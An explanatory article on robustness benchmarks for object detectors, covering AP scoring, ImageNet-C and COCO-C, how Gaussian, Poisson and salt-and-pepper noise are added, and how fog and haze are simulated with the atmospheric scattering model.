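# Synthetic Noise and Weather Corruptions as a Robustness Test for Object Detectors

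## What is a corruption benchmark for object detectors?

An object detector is a program, now almost always a neural network, that locates and names the objects in a photograph. Researchers usually score detectors on clear photographs. A corruption benchmark scores them again on the same photographs after adding controlled damage, such as random noise or artificial fog. The difference between the two scores measures how much the detector depends on clean input. A compact version of the test uses three kinds of noise (Gaussian, Poisson and salt-and-pepper), similar to what dim light and faulty electronics produce, and three kinds of weather (snow, haze and fog).

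### Scoring a detector

For each photograph, a detector outputs a list of entries, each with a rectangle (the bounding box), a class such as "dog", and a confidence. *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms* (Padilla, Netto and da Silva, 2020) describes this format as common to otherwise different detectors. Human annotators have already drawn the correct boxes, which are called the ground truth.

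The scoring program decides whether a predicted box is correct by computing intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1. If two 100-by-100-pixel boxes start out aligned and one moves sideways by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 of the 12,000 pixels they cover, an IoU of 0.67. Moving it by 50 pixels instead lowers the IoU to 0.33. In PASCAL VOC, an annual contest that ended in 2012, a box needed an IoU above 0.5 to count as correct. Extra boxes on the same object counted as errors. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, gives the example of five detections of one object, which counted as one correct detection and four false ones.

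Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right. Recall is the share of the true objects that it found. (Plain accuracy won't do, because a photograph has endless places where a detector rightly draws nothing.) Now suppose that a small test set contains four dogs, and that a detector returns five boxes with the class "dog". The scoring program ranks them by confidence and works down the list:

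| Rank | Confidence | IoU with a dog | Right at 0.5? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.92 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.67 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.82 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. To smooth the curve, the program replaces the precision at each level of recall with the highest precision at that level or any higher one. Here precision is 1 over the first half of the recall range, 0.75 over the next quarter, and 0 over the last quarter because the detector never found the fourth dog. So AP = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.6875, or 68.8 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. A fall from 68.8 to 58.8 is a loss of 10 AP points.

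That figure is AP50, the AP at an IoU threshold of 50%. COCO, a Microsoft dataset with 80 classes of everyday objects, has a stricter main score, which averages AP over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. In the example, the second box (IoU 0.67) stops counting at 0.70, the fourth at 0.85 and the first at 0.95. AP is 68.8 at the four loosest thresholds, 37.5 at the next three, 25 at the two after that and 0 at the last. The average is 43.8, which is 25 points lower than AP50 for the same boxes. Both contests then take the mean over classes, which is called mAP in many papers and AP in COCO.

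The choice of threshold can even reverse a ranking. In the COCO results that Padilla and colleagues collected, YOLOv3 beats a version of the older detector Faster R-CNN on AP50, by 57.9 to 55.7, but loses to it on the stricter score, by 33.0 to 34.9. A detector's score also depends on how finely a program samples the curve. In an example with 24 boxes and 15 objects, Padilla and colleagues get 26.84 with 11 recall levels (the older PASCAL method) and 24.56 with every point.

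AP depends only on the order of the confidences, not on their size. If fog halved every confidence and changed nothing else, AP would stay the same. But a working system usually discards boxes below some fixed confidence (*Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) mentions an online detector with a cutoff of 0.8), so it would start to miss objects.

### Corruptions, adversarial perturbations and labels

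A corruption alters an image without using any information about the detector. A program that adds Gaussian noise, for example, would add the same noise for any detector. Corruptions therefore differ from adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly and carefully to make one particular network fail.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) distinguishes corruption robustness from adversarial robustness. Let f be a classifier, x an image and y its correct class. Corruption robustness is the average, over corruptions c, of the probability that f(c(x)) = y. Adversarial robustness is the minimum, over every change δ smaller than a set limit, of the probability that f(x + δ) = y. Because corruption robustness is an average, a classifier can score well on it and still fail on the particular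 δ an attacker searches for.

Hendrycks and Dietterich reserve the word "perturbation" for a separate test of whether a classifier's answer stays steady across nearly identical frames. Detection papers use the word more loosely. *OD-VIRAT* (2025), a benchmark for surveillance cameras, uses it for ordinary Gaussian noise and snow.

Corruption benchmarks avoid the cost of annotating new images because the original labels still apply. Adding noise to a photo of a dog changes the pixel values but doesn't move the dog, so its bounding box and label remain correct. The clean and corrupted images also show the same objects from the same angle, so the corruption alone accounts for any difference in score. Comparing photos taken in clear weather with photos taken in real snow would mean comparing different streets on different days.

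The elastic transform is the one exception in the standard set. It stretches and squeezes small regions of the image, which moves the objects but not their boxes. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* that part of the apparent loss in performance is then a mismatch with the annotations. None of the six noise and weather corruptions shifts objects in this way, but at the strongest settings a distant car may vanish, and the scoring program will still count it as a miss.

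### Training, fine-tuning and unseen corruptions

Training sets a network's weights, its internal numbers, through repeated small corrections on labelled images. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually brief and on somewhat different data. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, commonly cropped or mirrored ones. Noise-augmented fine-tuning combines the two by training an already trained detector further on a mixture of clean and corrupted images, with the original labels. The natural baseline is a standard detector, which was trained without corrupted images added for robustness.

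After such fine-tuning, the choice of test corruptions matters a great deal. If the extra training used Gaussian noise and fog, then Gaussian noise is a seen corruption and snow is an unseen one, although the test photographs are new in both cases. A high score on a seen type may mean only that the detector has learned to cope with that particular corruption generator. Scores on unseen types are a better guide to how the detector will perform under conditions that nobody simulated.

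### From ImageNet-C to COCO-C

The modern form of the test comes from image classification, where a network gives one label to a whole picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich created ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the validation images of ImageNet, the field's standard classification dataset. They describe the severities as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing". Where they could, they varied the corruption randomly between images, so that each image gets a different fog cloud, for example.

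| Group | The 15 test corruptions | Extra type for validation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | speckle noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transform, pixelation, JPEG compression | saturate (more or less colour) |

The first results showed that newer classifiers were more accurate than older ones but degraded no less under corruption. Between AlexNet, the network that began the deep-learning boom in vision, and the later ResNet-50, the error rate on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9%. Yet the extra error caused by corruption was about 5% larger for ResNet-50 than for AlexNet on the benchmark's relative measure.

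*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applied the same 15 corruptions to test images for object detectors. The work was motivated by driving, and the paper shows Faster R-CNN failing on an image with added snow in which a person can still see the objects clearly. PASCAL-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C are corrupted versions of the PASCAL VOC 2007 test images, the COCO 2017 validation images, and the validation images of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes.

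The ImageNet-C code had fixed image sizes built in, many of its corruptions required square images, and it could not handle the 2–3% of PASCAL and COCO images that are greyscale. The Tübingen group therefore rewrote it as a small library that accepts images of any shape.

The benchmarks apply every corruption at every severity to each test image, which turns COCO's 5,000 validation images into 375,000 corrupted ones. The score is AP50 on PASCAL-C and the stricter COCO average on the other two, so PASCAL-C and COCO-C scores are on different scales. Entrants report the clean score, the mean score over all 75 combinations of corruption and severity (mPC), and mPC divided by the clean score (rPC). *Corruption Benchmarking*, the documentation for the test in the MMDetection toolbox, numbers clean data as severity 0 and warns that results vary slightly from run to run because the corruptions are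 random.

The protocol also rules out training on the 15 test corruptions. Michaelis and colleagues argue that no one can foresee every condition a car will meet, so it makes sense to measure performance on a wide range of corruptions that the detector has never trained on. Developers can use the four validation types to check their progress. Hendrycks and Dietterich had set a similar rule because fitting the test corruptions directly would lead researchers to overestimate robustness. They allowed training with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and asked anyone who broke the rule to say so.

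Fine-tuning on Gaussian noise breaks the rule against training on the benchmark's 15 test corruptions. The experiment can still be useful, but its Gaussian score no longer measures robustness to an unseen corruption, and a single average over seen and unseen types becomes hard to interpret. The maintainers who repackaged the library on the Python package index PyPI as *imagecorruptions imaug* advise people who insist on training with the 15 to test on the four validation types instead. Those four differ in how new they are to a detector trained on Gaussian noise. Speckle noise is similar to Gaussian and shot noise, so I would call it a weak test of novelty on its own, but spatter is not closely related to any of the noise types.

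### Where the six corruptions fit

Five of the six have a counterpart among the 15. Gaussian noise, snow and fog appear under the same names, and Poisson noise appears as shot noise, another name for it. Salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels black or white. It is close to impulse noise, which Hendrycks and Dietterich describe as its colour analogue. A result for one is a fair guide to the other, though the two operations are not the same.

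The standard set of corruptions doesn't include haze, so researchers who want to test it need another source, such as HazyDet, a dataset of hazy drone views. Becker and colleagues class HazyDet as a physically grounded simulation, in which the effect depends on the distance to each object. The fog in the standard set is a simpler image operation. If a study reports results for both haze and fog, the difference may therefore reflect how the images were generated as much as the kind of weather.

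The mix of corruptions also differs. Three of the six are noise, compared with three of the 15, and the six include no blur or digital corruptions. The same detector tested on the same photographs would therefore have a different average score over the six than over the 15.

This problem is general, because later researchers have mostly chosen their own subsets and settings. *OD-VIRAT* covers four corruptions, including the awkward elastic transform. *WiSE-OD* (2025) uses the familiar corruption types and severities, but applies them to infrared images and reports AP50. Becker and colleagues even found several different datasets called COCO-C. In one, by Oksuz and colleagues, each image receives a single corruption at a single severity. In another, by Liu and colleagues, the corruptions imitate broken camera parts and are unrelated to the original 15.

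Severity levels also aren't comparable across corruption programs. Becker and colleagues measured two programs that both offer "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure in decibels of how closely an altered image matches the original (higher is closer). The ImageNet-C version measured 27.5 dB at level 1. The other program, from research on perceived image quality, left the picture practically unchanged at level 1 and reached a similar 27.4 dB only at level 3. A detector that "survives severity 3" has therefore handled stronger blur in ImageNet-C than in the other program. Results are safe to compare only between detectors tested with the same images, corruption code, severities and AP definition, which in practice usually means detectors within one study.

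## How are Gaussian, Poisson and salt-and-pepper noise added to an image?

A colour photograph stores three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for every pixel, one each for red, green and blue. A noise program divides them by 255, so that 0 means black and 1 means full brightness. It then changes each value at random and converts the results back to whole numbers. Gaussian, Poisson and salt-and-pepper noise differ in the rule for the random change, and each rule has a single strength setting:

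| Severity | Gaussian: standard deviation σ | Poisson: photons at full brightness c | Salt-and-pepper: fraction replaced p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 60 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 25 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 12 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 5 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.27 |

These are the ImageNet-C settings as they appear in the adapted copy of the code in yamle, a Python machine-learning library. The *imagecorruptions* library for detectors descends from the same code, and its PyPI page lists no change to the noise strength. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Instance Segmentation Models* (2021), Altındiş, Dalva and colleagues used the severity 3 values on COCO photographs because they found that level realistic and challenging enough.

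For images up to 32 pixels wide, the yamle code uses a σ of at most 0.10, which lies between severities 1 and 2 in the table. Severity 5 is therefore much milder on these images than on COCO.

### Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise imitates the random electrical disturbance in a camera's sensor and amplifier. It shows most in dim light, when the signal is weak. If x is the original value, the new value is

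x′ = clip(x + ε), where ε is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

"Clip" replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. The code draws a separate ε for every value in the image, so the errors are independent between neighbouring pixels and between the three colours within a pixel. About two thirds of the draws lie within one σ of zero, which at severity 3 is 46 steps up or down on the 0–255 scale.

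A grey pixel stored as 102 becomes 0.4 after the division. If the draw is +0.25, the new value is 0.65, which the program multiplies by 255 and rounds down to 165. A draw of −0.5 would give −0.1, which the program clips to 0.

### Poisson noise

Photons arrive at random moments, so a pixel can collect different numbers of them in two identical exposures of the same grey wall, even with perfect electronics. If a pixel collects λ photons on average, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of collecting exactly k as e^(−λ) λ^k / k!. The variance of the count is also λ.

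The code treats each value as an expected photon count. It multiplies x by c, draws a count k from the Poisson distribution with mean cx, and divides by c again:

x′ = clip(k / c).

The constant c is the number of photons that a fully bright value would collect on average. The count has variance cx, and dividing the count by c divides its variance by c², which leaves a variance of x/c and a standard deviation of √(x/c). A smaller c means stronger noise, because random variation is larger relative to the count when there are few photons. At severity 5, c is only 3, and every value in the image is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

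Unlike Gaussian noise, Poisson noise depends on the picture. Bright areas get the largest errors, and a black pixel stays black because its expected photon count is zero. *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026), a study of noise-resistant image classifiers, extended the strength scales well beyond severity 5. At the top of these scales, Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise left almost nothing of the picture, while under Poisson noise the objects were still recognisable against a clean black background. The same Poisson severity is therefore a very different test on a night scene than on a snowfield, where the errors are much larger.

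### Salt-and-pepper noise

Salt-and-pepper noise imitates dead pixels and bits flipped in storage or transmission. Each value becomes 0 with probability p/2, 1 with probability p/2, and otherwise stays unchanged. The ImageNet-C function for impulse noise does this by calling random_noise from scikit-image, a Python image-processing library, in salt-and-pepper mode.

A value x changes by x if it turns black and by 1 − x if it turns white, so the average size of the change is (p/2)x + (p/2)(1 − x) = p/2, regardless of the image. Cohen and Gilmore measured this on handwritten digits, which are mostly black background. Impulse noise at severity 4 (p = 0.17) changed the images by an average of 0.085 per pixel, or p/2. Poisson noise at severity 5 changed them by only 0.043 because it left the black background unchanged.

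### One grey pixel under all three

At severity 3, the three noises produce about the same root-mean-square (RMS) error in a value of 0.4. The RMS error is the square root of the average squared error, with each possible squared error weighted by its probability.

For Gaussian noise the RMS error is σ itself, 0.18. For Poisson noise it is √(0.4/12) = 0.183. For salt-and-pepper noise, the value falls by 0.4 with probability 0.045 and rises by 0.6 with probability 0.045, so the RMS error is √(0.045 × 0.16 + 0.045 × 0.36) = 0.153. (All of these are before clipping, which makes little difference at 0.4.)

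But the errors have very different distributions:

| For a value of 0.4 at severity 3 | Gaussian | Poisson | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMS error | 0.180 | 0.183 | 0.153 |
| Average size of the change | 0.144 | 0.146 | 0.045 |
| Possible results after clipping | anything from 0 to 1 | 0, 1/12, 2/12, … 1 | 0, 0.4 or 1 |
| Chance of a change below 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 91% |
| Chance of a change of 0.4 or more | 2.6% | 3.3% | 9% |

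Gaussian noise changes nearly every value by a moderate amount. Poisson noise has a similar spread here but allows only 13 results, none of them exactly 0.4, so no part of a flat grey wall with that value keeps its original shade. Salt-and-pepper noise leaves most values untouched and destroys the rest. A simple filter that replaces each value with the median of its neighbours could repair much of that damage, because most of the neighbours are unchanged. The same filter would do less for Gaussian noise, because nearly all the neighbours are wrong too.

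The three RMS errors are nearly equal at a value of 0.4 but differ for black and white values. Before clipping, a black value has an RMS error of 0.18 under Gaussian noise, 0 under Poisson noise and 0.21 under salt-and-pepper noise. For a white value, the errors are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.21. At severity 5, the errors differ even at 0.4, where they are 0.38 for Gaussian, 0.37 for Poisson and 0.26 for salt-and-pepper noise. Noise types with similar RMS errors can still lower a detector's AP by different amounts.

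### Choices that change the result

Noise programs differ, as blur programs do, partly because of clipping. Gaussian noise averages to zero, but clipping removes the negative errors from black pixels and the positive errors from white ones. At σ = 0.18, black areas brighten by 0.07 on average and white areas darken by the same amount. The standard Gaussian corruption therefore reduces contrast as well as adding noise, by about 14% at σ = 0.18 and about 30% at severity 5.

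skimage's *random_noise* documentation gives clipping as the default but allows users to switch it off. The Gaussian function in OpenDenoising's *Source code for data.utils.corrupt* does switch it off, which makes sense in research on noise removal, where people want errors with an exactly known distribution. A detector that expects ordinary 8-bit images needs the clipping. If a program converts −25 to an 8-bit number without it, the value can wrap around to 231, and a black pixel becomes nearly white.

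Differences in units can also cause mistakes. OpenDenoising specifies noise strength on the 0–255 scale. Its default of 15 is a σ of 0.06 on the 0–1 scale, which is weaker than severity 1, while severity 3 would be 46. The scikit-image function takes the variance instead, so a user who wants σ = 0.18 has to enter 0.0324. Entering 0.18 by mistake gives a σ of 0.42, which is stronger than severity 5.

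Some Poisson noise functions, such as the one in OpenDenoising, take only the image and have no strength setting. The code must then set c itself, and the obvious choice for an 8-bit image is c = 255, which counts each brightness step as one photon. At a brightness of 0.4, this gives a standard deviation of √(0.4/255) = 0.04, half that of severity 1 and less than a quarter of that of severity 3. If a study using such a function found that Poisson noise was harmless, the most likely explanation would be that the function added hardly any noise. BasicSR, a toolkit for restoring damaged images, avoids this problem by including a scale setting in its Poisson function.

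Even verbal labels such as "low" don't match across tools. In Albumentations, a popular augmentation library, the shot-noise setting is the reciprocal of c, and the documentation describes 0.1 as roughly "low". That corresponds to c = 10, which falls between severities 3 and 4 in the table, although Albumentations applies the noise at a different stage, as explained below.

The main choice in adding salt-and-pepper noise is whether to corrupt each colour channel separately or whole pixels. The ImageNet-C code corrupts the red, green and blue values separately, each with probability p. At p = 0.09, the chance that a pixel stays unchanged in all three channels is 0.91³ = 0.75, so a quarter of the pixels change, mostly into coloured specks. For example, a grey pixel turns red if its red value is set to 1. In the per-pixel version, 9% of the pixels turn completely black or white. The RMS error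 is the same in both versions. *Imagecorruptions* also applies the noise per channel, while *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026), a study of interpretable image classifiers, applies it per pixel, with a probability that rises from 0.01 at severity 1 to 0.22 at severity 5.

The same choice exists for the other two noises. BasicSR has an option for grey noise, which applies the same disturbance to all three channels. Independent errors partly cancel when the channels are averaged to get a pixel's brightness, so Gaussian noise of 0.18 per channel disturbs brightness by only about 0.10, compared with the full 0.18 for grey noise.

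The random seed determines which random numbers the computer draws. The basic *imagecorruptions* call takes an image, a corruption and a severity, but no seed. The augmentation library imgaug, which has a wrapper around *imagecorruptions*, gets repeatable results by temporarily setting the seed of NumPy, the numerical library that draws the numbers. Setting the same seed before every image is a mistake, because all images of the same size then get the same pattern of Gaussian noise, and a detector fine-tuned on them could learn that pattern instead of learning to cope with noise.

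Cohen and Gilmore used a fixed seed for each combination of noise type, severity and image, so that they tested every network on the same corrupted images. When they repeated four of their comparisons with three new sets of noise, the average advantage of one classifier over another across severities 1 to 5 had a standard deviation of only 0.09 to 0.26 percentage points. With 1,500 test images, random differences in the noise mostly average out. Their test was classification rather than detection, but the same averaging should happen over COCO's 5,000 validation images.

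The ImageNet-C instructions, reproduced on ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)* page, recommend downloading the saved images rather than generating new ones, which removes the randomness from the noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that the saved files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. A researcher who adds the noise in memory and passes the image straight to the network is therefore running a slightly different test.

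### Adding noise before or after resizing

Most detectors resize each photo to a fixed input size. If the noise is already there, resizing changes it too.

Shrinking an image after adding noise weakens the noise. When a program shrinks an image to a quarter of its width and height, each new pixel replaces a block of 16 old ones. Area interpolation averages all 16. Averaging n independent errors divides their standard deviation by √n, so a standard deviation of 0.18 drops to 0.045, well below severity 1. Bilinear interpolation in its common form blends at most four old pixels, no matter how much the image shrinks, and in this example leaves 0.09. If the program adds the noise after resizing, the detector receives the full 0.18.

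Niżeniec, Iwanowski and Gahbler (2026), in *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics*, show how much the resizing method can affect detection scores on noisy images. They fine-tuned five versions of YOLO, a family of fast detectors, to recognise 23 kinds of workshop tools photographed from above a robot's workspace. For the test, they added strong salt-and-pepper noise at the original resolution and then resized the images in two ways. YOLOv8 scored 81.2 mAP on undamaged images, 78.3 on noisy images resized with area interpolation, and 29.4 on noisy images resized with bilinear interpolation, which YOLO normally uses. The other four versions scored between 74.6 and 79.5 with area interpolation and between 21.8 and 28.5 with bilinear.

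So one line of preprocessing made a difference of nearly 50 points, far more than the choice between YOLO versions did. However, the detectors' fine-tuning images had included weaker salt-and-pepper noise, and the effect might be larger or smaller for a network trained without any.

Niżeniec and colleagues also tested on COCO, where they added the noise after resizing the images. Noise was among the most damaging distortions there, whereas mild noise had done little harm on the tool photos. They suggest that area interpolation had smoothed away some of the noise in the tool photos. The arithmetic above supports that explanation, but the COCO comparison can't prove it, because the two datasets also differ in their objects, backgrounds and number of training images. They didn't test it directly by adding the same noise before and after resizing on a single dataset. Their comparison of interpolation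 methods is stronger evidence because it used the same images and the same noise.

They argue for adding noise before resizing because real noise enters at the camera's own resolution. That seems right for a robot with a high-resolution camera, but it also means a severity number is incomplete without the image size, the order of the steps and the resizing method. For example, σ = 0.18 is a hard test on a photo that is already 640 pixels wide, but a mild one on a 4,000-pixel-wide photo that the detector averages down to 640 pixels.

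### How real sensor noise differs

Simulated noise is added to a finished photograph, whereas real noise enters in the raw sensor reading, so the camera processes it along with the picture.

When a camera saves an image, it applies a brightness curve that changes how noise depends on brightness. The sensor's reading is proportional to the light, but the stored value is roughly the light raised to the power 1/2.2, which gives more of the available steps to dark tones. A stored value of 0.4 therefore corresponds to about 13% of full light. The ImageNet-C code doesn't undo the curve, so it treats 0.4 as 40% of the photons. The function in Albumentations' *ShotNoise* documentation undoes the curve, draws the photon counts, and applies the curve again.

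With c = 12, the grey pixel now receives an average of 1.6 photons instead of 4.8, and it turns completely black in about a fifth of the draws instead of under 1%. The noise also varies differently with brightness. If L is the amount of light, photon noise has a standard deviation of √(L/c). The storage curve multiplies small errors by its slope, L^(1/2.2 − 1)/2.2, so the noise in the saved picture has a standard deviation of L^(−0.045)/(2.2√c). As long as the photon counts aren't tiny, this changes by only about a fifth between 1% of full light and full light. Under the ImageNet-C formula, the noise nearly triples over the same range. So once a camera has saved the picture, real photon noise can look more like the benchmark's Gaussian noise than its Poisson noise.

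Other steps spread the noise over neighbouring pixels. Most colour sensors measure only one colour at each point, through a mosaic of filters. The camera fills in the two missing colours from nearby points, which is called demosaicing. In the simplest method, a missing green value is the average of the four green measurements around it, so an error of 0.2 in one measurement adds 0.05 to the green value of each of four neighbouring pixels. Noise-reduction software averages the pixels further, and JPEG compression discards some of the finest variation. The noise that reaches the detector therefore forms soft blotches several pixels wide, called spatially correlated noise. The three standard formulas can't produce this because they draw every value independently. The shot-noise function in Albumentations also draws independently for each pixel and channel, but the library has a separate film-grain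 function for correlated noise.

Correlation matters because of resizing. Shrinking an image fourfold with area interpolation cuts independent noise to a quarter, but it reduces blotches four pixels wide much less, because the errors within each block are mostly similar and don't cancel. A detector could therefore do well on simulated noise that resizing removes and do poorly on real noise of the same standard deviation. It could also do better on real noise, because the camera's noise reduction may already have removed the sharp pixel-to-pixel contrasts that cause errors in the simulation. A more realistic simulation would add the noise to raw sensor data and then run the camera's whole processing chain, but COCO and PASCAL VOC contain only finished JPEGs.

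## How are snow, haze and fog simulated?

The three noise formulas do not account for where an object is in the scene, but the effect of fog depends on distance from the camera. A car ten metres away looks almost normal, while one at the end of the street fades into grey. A program that adds realistic fog to a clear photograph therefore needs each object's distance.

### The scattering model

Most fog simulators use the same equation:

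I = Jt + A(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd).

- J is a pixel's value in the clear photograph, and I is its value in fog.
- d is the distance in metres from the camera to whatever the pixel shows.
- β is the attenuation coefficient, the fog's thickness per metre.
- t is the transmission, the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera unscattered.
- A is the airlight, which is daylight that the droplets scatter into the camera. Very distant objects fade to this colour.

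Suppose a dark car has a pixel value of 60, the airlight is 230 and β is 0.02 per metre. At 50 m, βd is 1, so t is 1/e, or 0.37. The car contributes 60 × 0.37 = 22 and the airlight contributes 230 × 0.63 = 145, so the pixel becomes about 167, a light grey. If the wall just behind the car was 60 levels brighter in the clear photo, it is now 22 levels brighter, because the fog multiplies both values by 0.37 and adds the same airlight to each.

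| Distance | Transmission t | Value of the car | Contrast with the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear photo | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 m | 0.82 | 91 | 49 |
| 25 m | 0.61 | 127 | 36 |
| 50 m | 0.37 | 167 | 22 |
| 100 m | 0.14 | 207 | 8 |
| 150 m | 0.05 | 222 | 3 |

The outline of the car stays perfectly sharp in this model and only gets fainter.

Simulated fog is easier for detectors than real fog in two ways. First, the equation multiplies everything in the clear photo by t, including the camera's noise, so the noise fades along with the car. In real fog, the light loses contrast before it reaches the sensor, which then adds its usual noise. Second, the equation describes light, but programs usually apply it to the stored values, which the camera has already adjusted with a brightness curve. If a program undid the curve first (using the power of 2.2) and reapplied it afterwards, the car at 50 m would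 come out at 189 instead of 167, and its contrast with the wall would be 9 levels instead of 22.

Few people have a feeling for a β of 0.02, so researchers often convert it to visibility. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, define visibility as the greatest distance at which t is at least 0.05. Solving exp(−βV) = 0.05 gives V = 2.996/β. They used the scattering model to make Foggy Cityscapes, a foggy version of the Cityscapes street scenes, at five densities:

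| β per metre | Visibility | Contrast left at 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | about 600 m | 78% |
| 0.01 | about 300 m | 61% |
| 0.02 | about 150 m | 37% |
| 0.03 | about 100 m | 22% |
| 0.06 | about 50 m | 5% |

Later studies mostly use the first three, but even visibility in metres isn't fully standardized. *Robust Object Detection in Challenging Weather Conditions* (Gupta, Kotlyar and colleagues, 2024) calculates β as 3.912/V, which corresponds to a contrast threshold of 0.02 instead of 0.05. Its fog with a visibility of 150 m has a β of 0.026 and leaves 27% of the contrast at 50 m, compared with 37% in Foggy Cityscapes at the same visibility.

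### Haze and fog

Simulations usually use the same equation for haze as for fog, with different settings. Sakaridis and colleagues call the two processes "essentially similar" and borrow their fog model from research on removing haze. Meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1 km, which corresponds to a β of at least 0.003. Haze is thinner and consists of smaller particles, which scatter blue light more strongly than red, so a distant hillside looks bluish in haze and white or grey in fog.

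Thin haze should barely affect a detector at street distances. At a visibility of 2 km, an object 50 m away keeps 93% of its contrast. If "haze" lowers accuracy a lot in a study, either the objects are far away, as in drone pictures, or the haze is really fog. *D-YOLO a robust framework for object detection in adverse weather conditions* (2024) describes its training images as synthetic haze, sets β between 0.07 and 0.12, and calls the resulting dataset VOC-FOG. If its distances were in metres, visibility would be between 25 and 43 m, which is very dense fog.

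The airlight is often a fixed number. Both D-YOLO and *FogGuard* (2024), another detector for foggy scenes, set it to 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, a medium grey. Fog of this colour brightens dark cars and darkens white ones. Sakaridis and colleagues instead estimate the airlight from a pixel in each photo that should show sky. Their method sometimes picks something else, which gives the fog a physically impossible colour. Even a sky pixel can make the fog look wrong, because a clear blue sky produces blue fog. Gupta and colleagues choose the fog colour based on the scene's brightness and darken the photo before adding the fog.

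None of this changes the loss of contrast, which depends only on t. A detector trained on pale fog may still respond differently to grey fog.

### Where the distances come from

Cityscapes has unusually good distance information because its car carried two cameras side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the two views than a distant one, so software can calculate depth from the shift. But the raw depth maps have large holes and gross errors. To repair them, Sakaridis and colleagues first discarded the depth of pixels whose colours didn't match between the two views. They then divided each photo into about 2,000 patches and fitted a flat surface to every patch with enough good measurements. Each remaining patch took the surface of a nearby patch of similar colour.

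They then converted depth into distance along the line of sight. (A point 30° off the camera's axis at a depth of 50 m is 58 m from the camera.) Finally, they calculated t and smoothed it while preserving object outlines.

They also found that sunny photos make poor fog scenes, because hard shadows remain visible under the fog. From the 3,475 finely annotated photos, they kept only the 550 with an overcast sky and an airlight pixel that was sky. They kept all 20,000 coarsely annotated photos without this check, accepting lower quality to get more images.

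Errors in depth are still visible. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) attributes artefacts in Foggy Cityscapes to inaccurate depth and avoids them by using computer-generated streets, where the distance to every pixel is known. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) keeps the real photos but uses hand-drawn outlines of cars and people to decide where the fog should change abruptly. The improved dataset is called Foggy Cityscapes-DBF. The repairs may help a network less than they improve the look of the images. In a test on real fog, a network that labels every pixel scored 37.8 with the repairs, compared with 36.2 when each hole was filled from the nearest pixel.

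COCO and PASCAL VOC photos come from single cameras, so a neural network has to estimate the depth. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) used a network called MiDaS to add depth-dependent fog to COCO and ImageNet photos. *FogGuard* also uses MiDaS. The newest example, *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (Duong, Xiong and colleagues, September 2026), uses the more recent Depth Anything V2. Its "heavy" fog has a visibility of 300–500 m, so it is never denser than the middle of the three usual Foggy Cityscapes versions. At 30 m, a plausible distance for a worker on a building site, it leaves at least 74% of the contrast.

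MiDaS only estimates relative depth. Its output can show that a car is in front of a house, but it doesn't give the distance to either in metres. Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, rescale this output to run from 0 (near) to 1 (far) and use β values from 0.4 to 3.6. They point out that these values can't be compared with those of Foggy Cityscapes. With depth in metres, a β of 0.4 would produce very dense fog, but on their scale it lets through 67% of the light from the farthest point.

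Rescaling also changes how fog builds up with distance, because MiDaS estimates the inverse of depth. Suppose the rescaled values run from 0 for an object 5 m away to 1 for the horizon. An object at 50 m then gets 0.9 and one at 100 m gets 0.95. With β = 2.4, the simulated fog lets through 12% of the light from the first and 10% from the second. Real fog that let through 12% at 50 m would let through only about 1% at 100 m. The far half of a street may therefore look much too uniform in this simulated fog.

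Some researchers skip the estimate and invent the distances. IA-YOLO, an earlier detector for bad weather, uses a formula that *FogGuard* reproduces:

d = √max(W, H) − 0.04r,

where W and H are the image's width and height and r is the pixel's distance from the centre, all in pixels. In a PASCAL photo of 500 by 375 pixels, d is 22.4 at the centre and 9.9 in the corners. With β = 0.1, the centre keeps 11% of its contrast and the corners keep 37%.

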